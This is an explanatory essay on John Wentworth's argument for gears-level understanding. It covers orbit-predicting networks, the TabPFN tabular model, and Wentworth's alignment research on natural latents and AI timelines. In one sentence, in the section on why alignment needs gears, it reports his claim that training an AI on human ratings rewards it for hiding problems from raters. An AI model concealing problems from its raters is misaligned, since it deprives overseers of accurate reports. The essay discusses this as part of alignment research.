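The network failed on orbits partly because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each. At the start of training, it had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the network had learned only a rough map of space, which would make it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces. They trained new networks on a simpler version of the problem. They used ordinary coordinates and added noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn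 to cope with small errors.

These networks predicted orbits well, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they were given. Liu and colleagues checked this by looking for physical quantities in the networks' internal activity, which is a side channel in Wentworth's sense. A network given 100 positions represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. A network given only two positions represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

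The network that fitted ellipses predicted familiar orbits more accurately than the one that represented the mechanism, because many past positions help to average out noise, while a calculation from only two is more sensitive to errors. Liu and colleagues speculate that representing the mechanism would help in situations far outside the training data, which is where Wentworth expects gears to help, but their experiment doesn't test this.

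The researchers also knew which law they were looking for. They tried limiting the network to two positions because Newton's equations need only the current position and the previous one to predict the next. Reusing that earlier investment in understanding motion helped them build a network with the right gears, but the result does not show that a network would find an unknown law so easily.

### One model for thousands of tables

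The best evidence against a simple version of Wentworth's argument comes from predicting missing values in tables. Companies and scientists often have a table in which each row is a customer or patient and one column, such as whether a borrower will default, is missing for some rows. The usual approach has been to train a separate model on each table, but *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a single neural network, TabPFN, that people can apply to new tables without retraining it.

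TabPFN was trained on about 100 million artificial datasets. To make each one, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, fed random numbers into it, and recorded the values at some of its points as the columns of a table. The program then hid some of the values in one column, and TabPFN learned to fill them in. Given the complete and incomplete rows of a real table, TabPFN predicts the missing values in a single pass.

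Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. If it saves about four hours on each new table, the time saved equals the two weeks of training after roughly 84 tables, not counting the researchers' own time or the difference in hardware.

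Later versions have kept this lead. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports results on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that ranks methods by Elo rating. The new version is 130 points ahead of AutoGluon 1.6, a highly optimized system that combines many models, which corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. It also takes a fifth of the time.

TabPFN is therefore a capital investment in Wentworth's sense, but it isn't a gears-level model of any of the systems it is used on. Its predictions of which borrowers will default don't come with an explanation of how borrowers behave that someone could check separately. There are gears in its training data, because its developers assumed that most tables come from some network of causes and effects. Making this general assumption took far less work than studying each subject.

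The orbit experiment and TabPFN test different kinds of reuse, which is why their results seem to conflict. Vafa and colleagues' network did badly when they asked it new questions about the same system. Hollmann and colleagues' network did well on new systems, where the task was always to fill in a missing column. Satvik Beri had drawn this distinction in the comments on Wentworth's essay. Wentworth's case is strongest for someone who will ask many different questions about one system, and much weaker for someone who will ask the same kind of question about many systems.

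The usual benchmarks also leave out changing conditions. Hollmann and colleagues split each table at random, so the test rows came from the same source as the rest, much like the withheld data in Wentworth's gearbox contest. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) used nine datasets in which conditions had changed. In some, the mix of cases was different, as when a lender starts to attract younger borrowers. In others, the relation between the columns and the outcome had changed, as when a new bankruptcy law affects who defaults. XGBoost, an older method that builds a new set of decision trees for each table, was more accurate than TabPFN in both situations, though the gap was smaller when only the mix of cases had changed. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested more recent models on 14 datasets and found that the loss of accuracy ranged from negligible to catastrophic.

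These results support Wentworth's warning about distribution shift, but they don't show that a gears-level model would have solved the problem, because XGBoost is a black-box method too. A fair test would also include an expert-built model for each dataset and count the expert's hours. If the bankruptcy law changed, the expert might see which part of the model needed replacing, or might have left the law out of the model.

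### Finding drugs

In Wentworth's pharmaceutical example, a company with a black-box strategy tests thousands of chemicals for their effect on a simple marker of a disease. A company with a gears-level strategy searches the literature for factors that play a part in the disease, then runs experiments that hold some of them constant while varying others. It gradually builds a map of which factors act through which. Wentworth says the black-box strategy is much cheaper and faster. But if none of the chemicals works, the company has nothing to build on, while a map of causes could still help with the next attempt or with a related disease.

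Counting successful drugs by how companies found them would be a poor test of this claim. The count would leave out the money each strategy spent on failures, which is where Wentworth expects the two to differ most. It would also miss some of the benefits of understanding a disease. If a company studies one disease for ten years without finding a treatment, and a competitor uses its published results to treat another, only the competitor's project counts as a success. The categories also overlap, since a company can find a drug by blind screening, study why it works, and use the answer to design a better one. To measure the return on understanding, someone would have to track how later projects, including those at other companies, used the findings from each project, and compare the total benefit with the cost of all the attempts.

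## Wentworth's alignment research as a test of the investment

Wentworth has been making a large investment of this kind himself. In December 2021 he published *The Plan*, his strategy for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. He planned to work first on agent foundations, the search for a general theory of what agents, goals and world models are, and then use the theory to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He thought this had a better than even chance of working in time, and guessed that human-level AI was 10 to 15 years away. He has published an update at the end of each year since. Together these give an unusually long record of how much work one attempt to understand a system has taken and what it has produced, though most of that record comes from Wentworth himself.

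### Why alignment would need gears

Wentworth returns to the reasoning of the 2019 essay in *The Plan* when he explains why he wants mathematical proofs. He says that what he really needs is gears-level understanding, because his results have to generalize.

His example is modularity. A modular system has parts that interact a lot internally but little with each other, and both neural networks and living things tend to become modular. A researcher could train many networks on different tasks, measure how modular each one is, and fit a curve. Wentworth expects the curve to predict modularity very well until somebody builds a network unlike the ones used to fit it, which engineers do all the time.

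The gears-level alternative is to work out why training and evolution produce modules. For Wentworth, a good answer would look much like a proof. It would identify the necessary conditions and show why each is necessary, so that if a condition changed, a researcher could rework that step and keep the rest. It would also help people design new systems. For example, if modules arise because goals keep changing, an engineer who wanted a network with clearer internal parts would know to vary its training tasks.

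Wentworth argues that trial and error, which many people prefer as a way to improve alignment, only works if you can recognize an improvement. A company can run A/B tests on its website for years without becoming profitable if it measures the wrong thing. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he adds that further attempts rarely fix a problem nobody has noticed, and that training an AI on human ratings rewards it for hiding problems from the raters. He accepts that trial and error will solve many problems, but since developers will solve those anyway, he thinks extra effort should go to the others.

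Wentworth illustrates a sound measure with electronic equipment that leaks a radio signal. Engineers might ensure that the leak has zero correlation with the secret signals inside, but an adversary could still extract information from more complicated statistical patterns. Ensuring that the mutual information is zero rules out every kind of statistical dependence, so no adversary can learn anything from the leak. He wants measures for alignment that hold up equally well under pressure.

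### Choosing what to understand

Wentworth started with abstraction, the question of which high-level summaries of a system are good ones, because many other problems depend on it. Researchers who look inside a neural network need to know which of its internal structures count as concepts. A theory of self-replicating agents has to define what makes one bacterium a copy of another. People care about trees and other people, not quantum fields, so anyone who wants an AI to respect human values has to connect these everyday concepts to the physical world.

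Wentworth calls a problem like this a robust bottleneck. If it blocks many of the plans he can think of, it probably also blocks plans he hasn't thought of. In terms of the break-even calculation, he is choosing the model with the most future uses.

This choice has already proved useful in one way. During 2022 Wentworth became open to targets other than human values, such as corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to accept correction), and decided that the target should depend on what an AI's own concepts can express. His daily research didn't change, because he needed to understand abstraction either way.

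### What the gas theorem proves

Wentworth's standard example of a natural abstraction, a summary that very different minds would be expected to arrive at, is the energy of a gas. Molecules in a box keep colliding, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds. Almost all information about their initial state is soon lost, but the total energy remains because collisions conserve it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) explains that the best available prediction then depends only on the energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, since it follows from the physics of the gas.

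Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. David Lorell is Wentworth's main collaborator. Take two regions of the gas that are not too close together, X₁ and X₂, and let Λ be the average energy per molecule. (The paper uses temperature, which amounts to the same thing here.) Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, further details of one region don't help you predict the other.

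  P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from either region alone.

  Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation is the conditional independence that Wentworth used in 2020 to define a good gear. Redundancy rules out some candidates that satisfy mediation, such as a list of every molecule's position and speed, which nobody could reconstruct from one region.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both regions but think about gases differently. Alice uses Λ, and Bob uses another summary, B, which also satisfies mediation. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows B can calculate Λ, because B has to include everything the two regions have in common. That includes Λ, since each region contains full information about it.

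Conversely, if Alice wants this guarantee whatever summary Bob uses, she has to use a natural latent. Bob could use a complete description of the first region as his B, because it trivially satisfies mediation, so he must be able to calculate Alice's summary from the first region alone. He could also use the second region, so he must be able to calculate her summary from that region alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

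Real gases meet the conditions only approximately, so it matters that the theorem tolerates small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch of flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a single flip of a fair coin. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

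The same reasoning could apply to scientific concepts. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a dialogue with someone evaluating his grant application, Wentworth imagines a medieval thinker who believes all oaks share a mysterious essence. A modern biologist can estimate the typical oak genome from a few trees. If the essence accounts for everything oaks have in common, it must include the information in that genome, though the medieval thinker has never heard of genes.

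These results depend on some strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must already agree about the predictions and about how to divide the world into parts. Some systems have no natural latent. Bob's concepts must also account fully for the connection between the parts, and the evaluator pointed out that an AI might just use an enormous look-up table. Wentworth answered that there are reasons to expect otherwise, but that they are a separate argument. Good predictions don't guarantee convenient concepts, as with the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly but failed to recover the force law. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so somebody still has to find it inside a real network.

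### The returns so far

In 2021 Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate by mid-2022, so that engineers could start using them to interpret neural networks. That didn't happen. He and another researcher basically failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. A more limited attempt on a small image-generating network went quite well.

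At the end of 2022, Wentworth disclosed his private estimate that the whole plan would take about eight years. He allowed three for the core theory and five for crossing the theory-practice gap, which means making a correct theory useful. That year, theory had gone considerably faster than he expected and practice slightly slower. He pointed out that this pattern can be a warning that a theory is losing touch with reality, but he thought the difference was still too small to worry about.

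A year later he and Lorell had natural latents, which handled approximation much better than his earlier mathematics, and they turned to practical work. They wanted to build a product because they needed better feedback. Wentworth told the grant evaluator that almost nobody had usefully built on his technical work, and that fewer than six people had found real technical problems in it.

The product was an image editor. Wentworth and Lorell planned to find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let users change them, for example to move one person's head. They tried to save time by doing the easiest and crudest thing at every step. After three to four months the editor didn't work very well, and they had learned little about why. At the end of 2024 Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics, which could eventually have led to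 a much faster simulator, had also produced nothing notable.

His shortcut ended like the failed drug screening in his 2019 essay, with little to build on. An earlier experiment had failed more usefully. He had searched for a simple probabilistic model inside a set of equations describing how *E. coli* bacteria move in response to chemicals. The answer was extremely unstable because the equations didn't pin down a single model. He concluded that the obvious ways of defining an agent leave out important constraints. That failure met Valentine's first test of whether a model has gears, because it pointed to a particular fault in the theory. The image editor's failure could have come from the theory, the network or any of the shortcuts.

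By the end of 2024, Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome at definitely below 50%, mainly because he had largely given up on other researchers settling on shared questions and methods. *The Plan* had relied on this happening within about five years, after which progress would speed up. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. Wentworth didn't think this was hopeless, since he thought working with Lorell had already brought a threefold gain. He also said their results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people.

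*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. One newcomer, who began working with Wentworth full time in January 2026, found that a few hours of his explanations provided about a week of material to study, and that Wentworth had never properly written much of it down. Few other people can use what he has learned until somebody does.

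In the 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as a foothold and say the main task now is to find the next one. They list several things they can't yet do. Their conditions can pick out the energy of a gas as important, but don't give the laws that connect energy with other quantities. The conditions also identify what information a good summary contains, but not how a mind would represent it, a gap critics had pointed out in 2023. They know even less about how neural networks come to represent patterns in the world. They did not report an answer to one question in this area, why networks become modular, which Wentworth had used four years earlier to explain why alignment needs gears.

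### Too much theory from too few cases

One reader of the 2025 update accused Wentworth of jumping from a few particulars to the most general principles, a mistake Francis Bacon had warned against four centuries earlier. The reader thought natural latents lump together very different things, such as one solid object and the whole category of trees, and suggested studying individual words in detail before attempting a general theory. Another reader compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

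Wentworth and Lorell consider a wide range of cases. They routinely ask how their mathematics would apply to a solid object that a computer represents in four different ways, and they have tested ideas on simulated magnets and chemical reactions. But the paper's examples of gases and dice are informal, and its only worked calculation is about coin flips. This is a narrow base for a theory that should eventually cover human values.

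The first reader also doubted that the theory would help with values even if it were correct. Physics makes energy a good summary of a gas for any observer, but concepts like love and humour may depend on having a human mind, a possibility the gas example does not rule out.

Other critics have objected to agent foundations as a whole. One said the field had persistently failed to make testable predictions about present or near-future systems. Another researcher replied with a prediction of their own, that language models would do reasonably well at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs without extra training. The researcher said an experiment had confirmed it. This is a real prediction, but it comes from a different line of work and doesn't support natural latents.

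A longer critique argued that most elegant mathematics never becomes useful, and that people remember only the exceptions. A defender of theory listed some of those exceptions, including relativity and Turing machines, and added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answered that such theories succeeded because scientists later tested them.

The critic was responding to a researcher who could hardly imagine how experiments would be relevant, a view Wentworth doesn't hold. He says in *The Plan* that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and he counts crossing the theory-practice gap as part of understanding. He expects crossing it to be very hard the first few times and easier after that, just as new electronic devices became much easier to invent once one transistor worked. A lack of products after five years is therefore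 compatible with his plan, but it leaves outsiders with very little evidence for telling a slow investment from a failed one.

When a reader suggested in 2024 that theoretical results in other settings might not count as much progress on neural networks, Wentworth said he worried more about the opposite problem, that findings about today's networks may not carry over to tomorrow's. A chatbot's words are mostly just its answer, but a later system might work more like a society of chatbots talking to each other, and its words would then affect the world very differently. Researchers could therefore understand the chatbot correctly and still learn little that matters about the later system.

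This repeats the argument about distribution shift, and it is a good reason to study gases and bacteria as well as current AI. But a theory general enough for future networks should also work on current ones. The trouble with the image editor is therefore evidence against the theory, though only weak evidence because the attempt was so crude.

### How much time is left

An investment in understanding has to produce results before someone builds the dangerous systems. In *The Plan*, Wentworth said he would change strategy substantially only if he thought that about 18 to 24 months remained, and he repeated this in 2023. He expected to need less than 12 months to turn whatever he understood by then into a usable method, and he added a margin for delays. He thought that until then, even partial progress on the theory would be worth more than anything else he could do.

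In December 2024 Wentworth described two possible futures, depending on whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would soon lead to AI that could improve itself without human help. His best guess, though he wasn't very confident, was that they wouldn't, and that the excitement about them was very overblown. In that case he expected self-improving AI to take roughly ten more years, probably with a slump in AI within the next year or so. If he was wrong, he thought self-improving AI was probably two to three years away.

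Progress since then has not slumped, and it looks much more like the second future. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks*, from April 2026, put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, almost double the author's previous estimate. The author also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have even odds of completing fairly difficult software tasks that would take a person years, provided the results were cheap and easy to check. AI has not yet automated all AI research, so Wentworth's guess could still prove right about self-improvement. But the end of 2028 is only about two years away, so on the April estimate there is a substantial chance that his 18 to 24 months have already begun.

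His rule is hard to follow because timelines are so uncertain that there may be no clear sign when two years remain. It also assumes that there will be something to use by then. In 2021 Wentworth said that if he learned AGI was two years away, he would spend a few months improving his algorithms for finding abstractions and then mainly apply them to interpreting neural networks. The algorithms he hoped for didn't arrive on schedule, so this fallback is weaker than it looked. That strengthens the case for having other people work on cruder methods now, and Wentworth said in 2023 that ideally someone always would.

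AI could also shorten the wait by doing the theoretical work. Wentworth has long expected this to depend mostly on how well people understand the problem. He compares a person who asks AI to solve alignment to a client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. A better expert wouldn't help this client much, because the client doesn't know what to ask for. In the 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell accept that they will have to hand some work to AI if time is short. But they plan to keep working on the foundations until very late, because people would still have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish.

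Experience in physics partly supports them. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz describes guiding Anthropic's model Claude through a frontier theoretical research project in 2026. Claude was fast and tireless and went through more than 110 drafts, but it was sloppy enough that Schwartz found his own expertise essential for checking its work. AI has improved quickly since then and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Computers can also check many proofs, which reduces the need for an expert.

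Alignment theory is harder to hand over in this way, because much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. A computer could confirm that every natural latent satisfies Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, but deciding whether mediation and redundancy capture what people mean by a concept would take a different kind of judgement. If AI lets others prove similar theorems quickly, Wentworth and Lorell's theorems will lose some of their value as an investment. What the two have learned about which definitions fail, and why, should keep its value longer, provided they write it down.
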